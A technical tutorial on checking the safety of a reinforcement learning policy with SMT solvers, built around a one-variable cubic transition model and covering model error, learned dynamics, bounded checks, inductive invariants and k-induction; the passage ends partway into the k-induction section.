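# Verifying a reinforcement learning policy against a polynomial transition model with constraint solvers

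## What the check asks and what its answers mean

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward later. The trained controller is called a policy, a function that maps each state of a system (such as the position and speed of a cart) to an action (such as the force on the cart). Most policies today are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will act in a state that never came up in training. Engineers can test the policy by running it many times, but test runs cover only finitely many starting points, and a system with real-valued states has infinitely many. Formal verification tries to prove how the policy will behave from all of them.

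A proof about behaviour over time needs a transition model, a function that gives the next state from the current state and action. Feeding the policy's action into this model at every step produces the closed loop, which runs by itself from any starting state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual formal setting as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation containing the possible steps, and a set of initial states. A behaviour, or run, is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the relation. If the policy and the model are both deterministic, each initial state has exactly one run. Reinforcement learning research often uses random models, but a disturbance, which is a bounded unknown term in the transition, can stand in for the randomness. A safety property is the claim that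 no run enters a given set of unsafe states.

A system with a single state variable x serves as the running example. Its transition model is

x′ = x + 0.1(x³ + u)

where u is the action, x′ the next state and 0.1 the length of a time step. With u = 0 the state drifts away from zero, and it drifts faster the further out it is. The policy has to push it back:

u = 2 − relu(2x + 2) + relu(2x − 2)

Here relu(z) means max(0, z). The policy is a tiny ReLU network, a neural network built from such units, so it is linear on each of finitely many regions. When x is between −1 and 1, the first relu equals 2x + 2 and the second equals zero, so u = −2x. When x is above 1, u = −2, and when x is below −1, u = 2. The policy is therefore −2x clipped to the range [−2, 2].

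Let the initial states be the interval [−1, 1] and let every state outside it be unsafe. Inside the interval, u = −2x, so the next state is x + 0.1(x³ − 2x) = 0.8x + 0.1x³. Its absolute value is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so every step from [−1, 1] ends in [−0.9, 0.9]. This range lies inside [−1, 1], so no run ever leaves the interval.

### Asking for a violation

That argument took a little algebra and some luck with the choice of example. To hand the question to a machine, one turns it round and describes a bad step instead of a good one. The unknowns are x, u and x′, and the constraints are:

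- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- u = 2 − relu(2x + 2) + relu(2x − 2)
- x′ = x + 0.1(x³ + u)
- x′ < −1 or x′ > 1

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that checks whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints like this one has a solution. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for communicating with such solvers, defines the possible answers. Sat means that the solver has found a model, unsat means that it has established that there is none, and unknown means that the search was inconclusive. "Model" is used here in the logical sense of an assignment of values that meets every constraint, and is unrelated to the transition model.

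The constraints describe a violation, so unsat means that no value of x starts inside the interval and ends outside it, and the safety property holds. A correct solver returns unsat for the four lines above.

Widening the interval to [−1.5, 1.5] for both the initial and the safe states makes the query sat, and the solver can return x = 1.5 as a solution. At that state the policy gives u = −2, and the next state is 1.5 + 0.1(3.375 − 2) = 1.6375, which is outside the interval. Anyone can check this counterexample with a calculator. Over the next two steps the state grows to roughly 1.88 and then 2.34, and it keeps growing after that.

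The third answer, unknown, means the solver did not determine whether the constraints can be satisfied. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial page for the SMT solver cvc5, gives two common causes: the solver's procedure may be incomplete for that class of problem, or the solver may have hit a resource limit such as a time-out. A user can still request values for the variables after unknown, but SMT-LIB requires those values to satisfy the constraints only when the answer was sat. Values returned after unknown are therefore at most a candidate counterexample, which the user has to test.

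Two papers set the pattern for applying this to learned policies. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distilled neural networks into decision trees and used a solver to search for a solution to the negated property. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) distilled the network into a short program and proved the program safe for unlimited time. Both papers verified the simpler distilled policy, and Zhu and colleagues warn that such a proof does not carry over to the original network, which may behave in ways the program does not capture.

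### The policy alone and the closed loop

Much neural network verification leaves out the transition model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. The user supplies the policy f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, and the property fails exactly when some x in X has f(x) in Y. In the survey's example, a robot picks forward, left or right from distance readings. It must never pick forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a stated bound. A verifier can determine whether this requirement holds by analyzing only the network.

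Multi-step verification concerns the closed loop. For the same robot, the property is that, starting from any initial state, the robot is not in collision at any time t ≥ 0.

The first kind of guarantee does not imply the second, as the running example shows. The step-wise property "the policy always pushes towards zero" holds on the entire real line, since u is negative whenever x is positive and positive whenever x is negative. Yet starting from x = 1.5, the state diverges, because the cubic term contributes 3.375 and the policy can push back with at most 2. The two are equal where x³ = 2, at about x = 1.26. The policy's weights contain no information about the cubic term, so no analysis of the policy alone could find this failure.

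The implication also fails in the other direction. A step-wise violation is harmless, however bad the action, if no run reaches the state where it occurs. For example, the weakness at 1.5 does not matter to a system that always starts in [−1, 1].

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a case with higher stakes. Its designers proposed compressing a large lookup table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks, which became a standard benchmark for verifiers. A typical benchmark property covers a single step, such as requiring the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that satisfying such properties does not prove the system safe, since safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the networks advise a few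 seconds later. They checked the closed loop by computing backwards from the collision states rather than using an SMT solver. Their assumptions were favorable to the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. The search still usually took less than a minute to find encounters that end in a near mid-air collision. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisory turned it back in.

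Some of these would have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the vertical separation also shrinks, and found about seven unsafe ones. The protected aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of them, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Most tools don't work on the closed loop. Among the formal methods in the comparison table of Marzari and colleagues, only one is multi-step, and it concerns neural Lyapunov functions, a type of stability certificate from control theory. Multi-step methods are rare because reasoning about dynamics over many steps makes the problem grow quickly, while an off-the-shelf network verifier can check a step-wise property directly.

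### Why polynomials

Polynomial dynamics are transition models built only from sums and products of state and action variables. Many physical models have this form, and others can be approximated by polynomials over a limited range of states. For instance, Zhu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial parts of a pendulum's equations with Taylor polynomials.

The deeper reason is logical. Nonlinear real arithmetic, the logic of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, is decidable: there is an algorithm that answers every question in it correctly after finitely many steps. Alfred Tarski found the first one. A ReLU unit fits in too, because y = relu(z) just means "z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0". So the four-line query above has an answer that a machine can in principle always find, and the same goes for any query about a fixed number of steps of a ReLU policy on a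 polynomial model. (In principle: the running time can be enormous.)

Polynomial constraints over the real numbers become undecidable when the sine function is added, as Poonen (2012) explains in *Undecidable problems*. The function sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, so constraints that use it can force real variables to be integers. They can then express whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this. The construction needs the infinitely many zeros that sine has on the unbounded line. A pendulum's angle needs only a bounded range, where sine has finitely many zeros, so the construction doesn't work there.

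Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, note that decidability with the exponential function is known only if we assume Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory. They also note that, outside some very restricted theories, every procedure for functions of this sort is incomplete.

Sine and the exponential also make counterexamples harder to store and check. If polynomial constraints have any solution, they have one in algebraic numbers, meaning roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, and a solver can store such a number exactly. For instance, it can store the tipping point of the running example without rounding, as the root of x³ − 2 between 1 and 2. With sine or the exponential, the only solutions may not be algebraic, and Gallego-Hernández and colleagues point out that there is then no general algorithm even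 for checking whether a proposed solution is correct.

### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if everything it reports safe is safe in the model. It is complete if it eventually decides every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returns "unknown" is sound. Falsification, which only searches for counterexamples, is useful for finding bugs, but Manganaris and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee when it finds none.

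Many useful methods are sound but incomplete, usually because they replace the exact set of next states with a larger set that is easier to compute. Suppose a method uses only the ranges [−1, 1] for x and [−2, 2] for u, and treats the two as independent. It bounds the next state by 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 in absolute value, which is outside the safe interval, so the proof fails. But the next state reaches 1.3 only if x = 1 and u = 2, and the policy gives u = −2 at x = 1. This is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists in the approximation but not in the model. If the bound had been below 1, the proof would have been valid even though the approximation was crude.

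A soundness guarantee applies only to the system for which it was proved. Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. They prove that a "safe" verdict is correct for the rounded system, but note that it does not imply the original system is safe. They also prove that refining the grid eventually yields either a "safe" verdict for the rounded system or a real collision in the original.

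The check is decidable for any fixed number of steps, but the safety property has no step limit. Poonen reports a result of Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag about maps that multiply the state by a fixed matrix and clip each coordinate to [0, 1]. For a certain matrix, no algorithm can decide which starting points eventually reach zero when the map is repeated. Clipping to [0, 1] is relu(z) − relu(z − 1), nearly the same construction as the policy in the running example. The same difficulty therefore arises for a ReLU policy even when the next state simply equals the action. No method for unlimited time can be both sound and complete on all such systems.

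In the running example, one query about a single step proves safety for all future time because [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant. Such a set contains all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones, and no step leads out of it. Invariants can be hard to find, however, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

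## Building a polynomial transition model

The running example came with a transition model. For a real system, someone has to build the model, either by deriving it from the physics or by fitting a formula to recorded data, and both methods leave some difference between the model and the system. An unsat answer is a proof about the equations in the query, so it applies to the real system only if the query also allows for that difference.

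### From differential equations to steps

Physical laws usually give rates of change. Euler's method turns a rate into a step by assuming that the rate stays constant for the step's length h, so the next state is the current state plus h times the current rate. The running example comes from applying Euler's method to dx/dt = x³ + u with h = 0.1. The method always turns a polynomial differential equation into a polynomial transition model of the same degree, which is why Zhu and colleagues, among many others, use it.

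The rate actually changes during the step. Suppose the policy reads the state every 0.1 time units and holds its action in between, as a digital controller does. From x = 1, Euler's method gives 0.9, while the differential equation gives about 0.885. From x = 1.5, Euler's method gives 1.6375 and the equation gives about 1.70, so the transition model understates how fast the state escapes in this case.

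Taylor's theorem bounds the error of one step by h²/2 times the largest second derivative of the state during that step. The second derivative is 3x²(x³ + u). From any start in [−1, 1], the state moves towards zero at a speed of at most 1 + 2 = 3, so it covers at most 0.3 during the step and cannot leave the interval. Inside the interval, the second derivative is at most 3 × 3 = 9 in absolute value, so the Euler error is at most 0.005 × 9 = 0.045. Halving the step divides this bound by four, but a run of the same duration takes twice as many steps.

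A discrete model also leaves out what happens between sampling instants. This is harmless with a single state variable and a constant action, because the state cannot reverse direction within a step and so stays between the two sampled values. With two variables, the state can leave the safe set and return within a step. For example, if positions above 1 are unsafe, a cart that starts at position 0.99 with velocity 1 and a constant acceleration of −20 reaches an unsafe position of 1.015 after 0.05 time units. At the next sample, after 0.1 time units, it is back at 0.99 and moving backwards. Even a model that is exact at every sampling instant misses this violation.

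A simple remedy is to shrink the safe set. Every moment is within half a step of a sample, so a cart whose speed never exceeds 1 is always within 0.05 of a sampled position. If the solver proves that every sampled position is below 0.95, the cart's position stays below 1 between samples too. Another remedy is to use a reachability tool for differential equations, which computes an enclosure of all the states over each time interval.

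### Sine and cosine

Rotating parts bring in sine and cosine, which are not polynomials. Take a pendulum one metre long with a unit mass, balanced upright, where φ is the angle from the vertical, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. Gravity contributes 9.8 sin φ to the rate of change of ω. The Taylor polynomial of degree 3 replaces sin φ with φ − φ³/6, and its error is at most |φ|⁵/120. Adding the next term, φ⁵/120, lowers the bound to |φ|⁷/5040. The quality of either polynomial depends heavily on the range of angles:

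| Range of φ (radians) | Error bound, degree 3 | Error bound, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 0.00026 | 0.0000016 |
| up to 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0002 |
| up to π/2 | 0.080 | 0.0047 |
| up to π | 2.6 | 0.60 |

At φ = π the sine is 0 and the cubic gives about −2.03, so a model built for small swings is useless for a pendulum that turns over. For angles up to 1 radian (57 degrees) the cubic is good. Over a time step of 0.1 its error changes ω by at most 0.1 × 9.8 × 0.0083, or about 0.008. Euler's method does more damage: the second derivative of ω is 9.8 ω cos φ, which allows an error of 0.049 even if ω never exceeds 1. Raising the Taylor degree would gain little here and would burden the solver with higher-degree constraints. A shorter time step is the better investment. (OVERT, a tool for verifying systems with neural network controllers, encloses functions like sine between piecewise-linear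 bounds instead of using a polynomial.)

One can also keep sine and cosine exactly, by making them variables. With s = sin φ and c = cos φ, the chain rule gives

ds/dt = cω,  dc/dt = −sω,  dω/dt = 9.8s + u

These equations are polynomial and have no remainder for any angle, but they require an extra variable and the constraint s² + c² = 1, which excludes pairs (s, c) that no angle produces. If the policy takes φ as an input, φ has to stay in the model, and no polynomial equation relates it to s and c. The solver can then combine one angle with the sine of another and return a spurious counterexample.

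The recasting is exact only in continuous time. An Euler step sends s to s + hcω and c to c − hsω, which multiplies s² + c² by 1 + h²ω². With h = 0.1 and ω = 1, s² + c² grows by 1% per step, from 1 to about 2.7 after 100 steps.

If the only correction is to require s² + c² = 1 for the next state, the verification becomes unsound, because the Euler equations satisfy that constraint only when ω = 0. The solver then returns unsat for every moving pendulum, whatever the policy does, and the result looks like a proof of safety. A sound model first adds an error term to each Euler equation, wide enough to contain the true values of s and c, and then adds the constraint. To test for the mistake, one can remove the safety violation from the query and ask for any step with ω = 1, for which the solver must return sat if the model is consistent.

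### Fitting a polynomial to data

When the physics is unknown, engineers fit a polynomial to recorded behaviour. Sparse regression searches a library of candidate monomials for a combination of a few that matches the data. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) describes the best-known version, SINDy, and its extension to controlled systems, in which the library also contains powers of the action and products of the action with the state variables. For one state and one action up to degree 3, the library has ten monomials, and the differential equation of the running example contains only x³ and u. The library grows quickly, reaching 462 monomials for six variables up to degree 5.

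The sparsity weight in the fit controls how many terms survive. *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025) explains that a high weight gives a simple model that may leave out significant dynamics, while a low weight gives an overcomplicated one. Someone who plans to run a solver on the model has a further reason to prefer few terms, but this preference can produce a proof that doesn't hold for the real system. Suppose all the recorded data for the running example have |x| ≤ 0.3. The cubic term then changes the next state by at most 0.0027, which can easily disappear in measurement noise, and a strong sparsity weight removes it, leaving the model x′ = x + 0.1u. In this model [−1.5, 1.5] is an inductive invariant, since the policy moves every state in it towards zero, and a solver will correctly return unsat. But the real system leaves that interval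 from x = 1.5 in a single step.

Fitting can also be combined with exact recasting. Itani and Faulwasser (2026), in *Kernel-Guided Learning of Lifted Sparse Polynomial Models of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, assume that the user knows from the physics which non-polynomial functions occur, such as sine and cosine, and wants to learn the rest from data. They fit only the derivatives of the original state variables, as polynomials in the state together with s = sin φ and c = cos φ, and compute the derivatives of s and c from the chain rule. This keeps runs of the model on the circle s² + c² = 1 by construction. If the derivatives of s and c were fitted separately from data, errors in the fits would break the relation that the derivative of s is c times the derivative of φ, and runs could drift off the circle even in continuous time.

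Their procedure, KINDy, also estimates each equation's degree first, then fits a correspondingly smaller library. On a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), it found the true degrees when noise was low and ran up to 8.5 times faster than sparse regression on the full library. They prove that the chosen degree is never too low if the noise and regularisation are small enough and the data are sufficiently varied. The setting is favourable, however, because only the measured derivatives contain noise, not the measured states.

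### Putting the error into the query

The usual way to cover an error is to bound it and add it to the transition as a disturbance. The running example becomes

x′ = x + 0.1(x³ + u) + d,  −0.1 ≤ d ≤ 0.1

where d is one more unknown, and the solver may choose any value in its range. Without d, every step from [−1, 1] ends within 0.9 of zero, so with d it ends within 1 and the interval remains invariant. A bound of 0.1 is the most the example tolerates, because any larger d pushes the state out from x = 1. The Euler error of 0.045 fits within this budget. The interval is therefore invariant for the original differential equation as well, and 0.055 remains for other errors.

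An uncertain parameter can instead become a variable. If the cubic term has an unknown coefficient θ ≥ 0, the next state inside the interval is 0.8x + 0.1θx³. Its largest absolute value is 0.8 + 0.1θ, reached at x = ±1, so the interval is invariant if and only if θ ≤ 2. The query gains one variable, and its degree rises from 3 to 4 because θ multiplies x³.

A disturbance would work equally well for this interval, because with θ between 0 and 2 the cubic term differs from its nominal value by at most 0.1. On the smaller interval [−0.5, 0.5], the two encodings give different results. With θ as a variable, the next state is at most 0.4 + 0.025 = 0.425, so the interval is invariant. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, the next state can reach 0.4125 + 0.1 = 0.5125. The proof then fails because the disturbance bound is the same for every x, while the real error shrinks with x³. Recomputing the bound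 for the smaller interval gives 0.0125, and the proof succeeds.

Every such error bound holds on a stated domain, so the proof must also show that the state stays in that domain. An inductive invariant inside the domain is enough to show this, because the bound holds at every state in the invariant and no step leaves it. For example, a Taylor bound for angles up to 1 radian does not cover an invariant that includes 1.2 radians.

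If the true dynamics are a known function, a computer can prove a bound on the model's error. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReLU networks that replace complicated dynamics, and a polynomial replacement needs the same kind of certificate. The method divides the domain into boxes. In each box, it replaces the true function with its first-order Taylor expansion plus an interval that provably contains the remainder, and a network verifier then checks that the network's error stays within the tolerance ε. If the verifier finds a point that seems to violate this tolerance, the method evaluates the true function there. If the error does exceed ε, the method reports a violation. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again.

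The earlier approach used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions over the reals, for the same question. dReal exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of ten benchmarks with networks of three 64-unit layers. Mathiesen and colleagues certified all ten, including a spacecraft model with seven variables, in under 100 seconds each. But their method took 89 hours to certify a compressed network against a larger one with 4.2 million parameters.

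Another of their experiments shows why a low average error can't replace an error bound. They trained a network to predict 50 future states of a small quadratic system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, but the method still found 29 points where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. The method certified 99.03% of the domain, so a user could in principle keep the system inside the certified part.

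### Policies verified against learned models

If the true function is unknown, the error bound has to come from data. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, learned a neural network model, estimated an error range from its mistakes on validation data, and computed the reachable states under the worst error in that range. Such a bound covers only the conditions represented in the data. In the example with |x| ≤ 0.3, the largest observed error from the missing cubic term is 0.0027, but at x = 1.5 the error is 0.3375, which is 125 times larger. Adding the observed error to the model as a disturbance does not prevent the false proof for [−1.5, 1.5].

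Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, make the learned model part of training. Their system, VELM, searches for a formula for the next state, using arithmetic, sine and cosine, so its models are not always polynomial. It then adds an interval just wide enough to contain every transition recorded so far. For cart-pole, the formula contains the term 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58), where θ is the pole's angle. This is almost 0.3 sin θ, as the physics requires. With the constants as printed, the small difference gives a pole standing upright at rest a spurious angular velocity of about −0.003 per step. The interval has to cover such errors.

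VELM verifies a time-varying linear controller instead of the neural policy, because verifying the policy directly would take too long inside a training loop. It trains this controller, which has separate coefficients for each time step, to imitate the policy while remaining provably safe in the learned model. Flow*, a reachability tool rather than an SMT solver, proves safety by enclosing the possible states at each step in a polynomial plus an error interval. VELM then uses the verified region as a shield. It applies the neural policy's action if that action keeps the next state inside the region, and otherwise applies the linear controller's action.

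Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks with up to seven state variables. After the first, unshielded round of data collection, VELM had almost no safety violations, and it had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that plans over a linearised neural model. Learning the formulas took about 9% of the running time and building the shields about 28%. On the seven-variable task, a molecular network that starts close to its unsafe region, the shield intervened in 49% of steps and the policy earned less reward than an unconstrained one.

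VELM's guarantee is probabilistic. If each real transition falls outside the model's interval with probability less than δ, the state is safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.001, this lower bound falls to 82% after 200 steps. Keeping it at 99% would require a δ of about 1 in 20,000. Wang and Zhu assume that enough data makes δ small, but they give no method for calculating it from the amount of data.

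Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, go further and assume that the transition function is a known ReLU network. They train the policy and verify it together, starting with a short horizon and extending it, and their program uses bounds from a network verifier as part of the training signal. Where one policy cannot cover all the initial states, they train several and choose between them by the initial state. The verified horizons were:

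| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The gain comes partly from choosing policies that are easy to verify, which can reduce performance. In lane following, the verified policy earned a reward of 214, against 383 for the best competitor. The policies had no violations in 500-step simulations from ten million sampled starting points, but the proofs cover only the horizons in the table, which Wu and colleagues name as the main weakness compared with an invariant. Another weakness is that the proofs apply to the networks, not to the vehicle and quadrotor equations they approximate, because the safety condition has no term for the approximation error.

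Two of the same researchers later addressed the missing error term. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction, a statistical method for building an interval from past errors so that it contains new errors with a guaranteed minimum probability. They run the model on held-out trajectories and score each by its largest weighted prediction error over all steps. With 999 trajectories and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the 990th smallest score sets the width of the interval. A new trajectory then stays within the interval at every step with probability at least 99%, regardless of the true dynamics or the model's accuracy, though a less accurate model produces a wider interval. Scoring whole trajectories avoids the compounding that weakens VELM's guarantee. Reachability analysis then checks that every state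 within the intervals is safe.

The 99% guarantee requires the new trajectory to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It no longer applies if the policy is retrained and visits different states, or if a motor wears and responds differently. Even when the guarantee applies, one trajectory in a hundred may leave the interval, and the safety proof does not cover that trajectory. The Taylor bound for sine, by contrast, holds for every angle in its range.

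### Testing the model against the system

No solver can check that a model matches a physical machine, so the match must be tested by experiment. The practitioner records transitions from the real system that were not used to fit the model, then checks whether each measured next state differs from the model's prediction by no more than the disturbance bound. A single reliable measurement outside the bound shows that the bound is wrong. VELM applies the same test during training and learns a new formula whenever a real transition falls outside the model's interval.

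The recordings should come from the policy that will be deployed and should reach the edges of the claimed invariant, where the margin is smallest. In the running example, these are states near ±1, since even a model without the cubic term passes near zero. If the differences between the model and the recordings grow eightfold when x doubles, the model lacks a cubic term. If they depend on the previous action, the actuator probably has a delay, and the model needs another state variable for it.

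If 300 independent runs all stay within the bound, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs from the same conditions would leave it. This calculation counts runs rather than single transitions because successive steps of one run resemble each other and are not independent evidence. A deployed system could still leave the bound, and the proof no longer covers it once that happens. It therefore makes sense to keep the check running after deployment and switch to a fallback controller when a transition leaves the bound.

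## Turning a safety property into solver queries

The four-line query for the running example checked for a single bad step. Similar queries can check for a whole run that reaches an unsafe state, or for a step that leaves a candidate invariant.

Three formulas are enough to write such queries for any system. I(x) holds if x is an initial state, U(x) holds if x is unsafe, and T(x, x′) holds if the closed loop can go from x to x′ in one step. In the running example, T(x, x′) consists of the policy's equation for u and the transition model's equation for x′. Below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

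### Checking a fixed number of steps

A bounded check covers all runs up to a chosen horizon k:

∃ x₀, …, xₖ: I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (U(x₀) ∨ … ∨ U(xₖ))

Unsat means that no run reaches an unsafe state within k steps. If the answer is sat, the solver returns the whole violating run, and the user can replay it in the model.

Suppose the running example starts anywhere in [−1.3, 1.3] and every state beyond ±1.5 is unsafe. In this closed loop a larger state always leads to a larger next state, so no run can overtake the one that starts at 1.3:

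1.3 → 1.320 → 1.350 → 1.395 → 1.467 → 1.583

A 4-step check correctly returns unsat, but a 5-step check returns sat, so a user who stopped at 4 steps would miss the violation. A longer horizon can still miss a violation. If the initial states extend only to 1.26, just above the tipping point at the cube root of 2 (about 1.25992), the first violation comes at step 21. Starting points closer to the tipping point take longer.

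There are two ways to write the k steps. The first is substitution, which replaces x₁ by its formula in x₀, then x₂ by its formula in x₁, and so on, until only x₀ is left. Each substitution multiplies the degree by 3, so the degree after k steps is 3ᵏ:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree in x₀ | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |

In the region where u = −2, the leading coefficient after five steps is 10⁻¹²¹. After six steps it is 10⁻³⁶⁴, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number. The policy has three linear regions, so there are up to 243 sequences of regions over five steps, each with its own polynomial. With more state variables, the formulas become impractical to write out, because a polynomial of degree 243 in four variables can have about 151 million terms.

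The other way is to keep x₁, …, xₖ as fresh variables and state one equation per step. The degree then stays at 3, and the 5-step query has six state variables and five actions. This is the usual choice, but the number of variables grows with the horizon. A model whose state has six variables needs 306 state variables for 50 steps. Each step also needs its own copy of the policy network, and *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) points out that this can make the running time grow exponentially. A solver that eliminates variables one at a time can also end up rebuilding the high-degree polynomials that substitution would have produced.

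### Checking a candidate invariant

An inductive check needs only one copy of the transition and covers unlimited time. The user supplies a candidate set C, and the solver receives three separate queries:

- ∃ x: I(x) ∧ ¬C(x)
- ∃ x: C(x) ∧ U(x)
- ∃ x, x′: C(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ ¬C(x′)

The first query describes an initial state outside C, the second an unsafe state inside C, and the third a step that leaves C. If all three are unsatisfiable, C is an inductive invariant and the system is safe. Finding a suitable C is a separate problem.

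For the running example, take C = [−c, c]. Because the closed-loop map is increasing and odd, the third query depends only on the next state from c. If c is at most 1, that state is 0.8c + 0.1c³, which is below c. If c is above 1, it is c + 0.1(c³ − 2), which is at most c exactly when c³ ≤ 2. The interval is therefore invariant exactly when c is at most the cube root of 2. With c = 1.2, every step from C ends within 1.1728 of zero, so the solver returns unsat. With c = 1.3, it returns sat, because 1.3 leads to 1.3197.

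For initial states in [−1, 1] and unsafe states beyond ±1.5, c = 1.2 makes all three queries unsat, which proves safety for all time. For initial states up to 1.3, no c works, because C has to contain 1.3. No other set would work either, because the bounded check has found a real violation.

A query about one step can still be hard. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, cite a project that computed certificates in about two minutes, but the SMT solver Z3 failed to verify them within a six-hour limit.

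Engineers often describe C by a barrier certificate, a function E that is at most zero on C and positive outside it. For example, E(x) = x² − 1.44 describes [−1.2, 1.2]. The three queries carry over directly, but Zhu and colleagues use a stronger third condition, E(x′) ≤ E(x) for every transition, including those that start outside C. The running example fails this condition at x = 2, where the next state is 2.6 and E increases. No polynomial satisfies all of their conditions on the whole line for this example. E would have to be positive on all the unsafe states, so it would eventually grow with |x|. Since states far from zero keep moving outward, E would increase along their transitions.

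The remedy is to impose the condition only on a fixed region around C, such as |x| ≤ 1.25. The stronger condition is popular because it is linear in the coefficients of E, which lets a fast convex solver search for them.

### Steps out of the set from states no run reaches

If the initial states are still [−1, 1] and the unsafe states still lie beyond ±1.5, but C is the set of all safe states, [−1.5, 1.5], then the third query becomes sat. The solver can return x = 1.5, which leads to 1.6375, although no run from [−1, 1] gets near 1.5. This is a counterexample to induction, a step of the model out of C that may start from an unreachable state. It shows that C is not invariant, but not that the system is unsafe.

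Oumer and colleagues note that a property that holds in every reachable state often fails to be inductive. Every safe system does have an inductive invariant, the set of its reachable states. Similarly, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate. But this result allows the certificate to be any function, and a solver query requires one with an explicit formula, such as a polynomial of modest degree.

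Given a counterexample to induction, the user first runs a bounded check with that state as the target. If the solver finds a run that reaches it, the system is unsafe. If not, the user can strengthen the candidate by removing states from it. In *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, de Moura, Rueß and Sorea generate such strengthenings automatically from failed proofs. This requires quantifier elimination, which turns a condition like "there is a next state x′ above 1.5" into a condition on x alone. Here that condition is x > 1.416, so the next candidate is [−1.416, 1.416].

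The new candidate isn't invariant either, since states just inside its edge step out of it. Repeating the procedure gives bounds of 1.363, 1.328 and 1.306. The bounds keep approaching the tipping point at 1.26 but never reach it, so every candidate fails. The proof succeeds only if a person or an algorithm jumps to a smaller set such as [−1.2, 1.2].

When the counterexample is reachable, strengthening can't help, and either the claim or the policy has to change. One option is to restrict the initial states. Zhu and colleagues automate this. When a proof fails, they halve the radius of the start region around a sampled initial state and synthesise a new program for the smaller region. They repeat this with further samples until an SMT solver confirms that the proved invariants together cover all initial states. If a user drops some initial states instead, someone has to ensure that the deployed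 system never starts in them.

The other option is to retrain the policy, which can only work if a better policy exists. For the set C, one can check this with a query that leaves the action open:

∃ x: C(x) ∧ ∀ u ∈ [−2, 2]: ¬C(x + 0.1(x³ + u))

A sat result means that at some state in C, every allowed action leads out of C. With c = 1.3, the solver can return x = 1.3, because even the strongest allowed action, u = −2, gives 1.3197. Retraining cannot keep the state in [−1.3, 1.3] without a stronger actuator. The badly trained policy u = −0.5x lets the state escape from anywhere beyond 0.71, but retraining it towards −2x would fix that.

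Alavi and colleagues draw the same distinction between inputs that the controller chooses and inputs that it doesn't. A safety proof must hold for every disturbance, so the query for a violation has only ∃ quantifiers, over states and disturbances. To prove that a safe action exists, the solver must search for a state where every action is unsafe. This adds an inner ∀, which usually makes the query much harder to solve.

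### k-induction

Another answer to a counterexample to induction is to require more history. Let P be the property to prove, such as ¬U. Ordinary induction assumes P in one state and proves it in the next. k-induction assumes P in k consecutive states and proves it in the one after:

∃ x₀, …, xₖ: P(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ P(x₁) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬P(xₖ)

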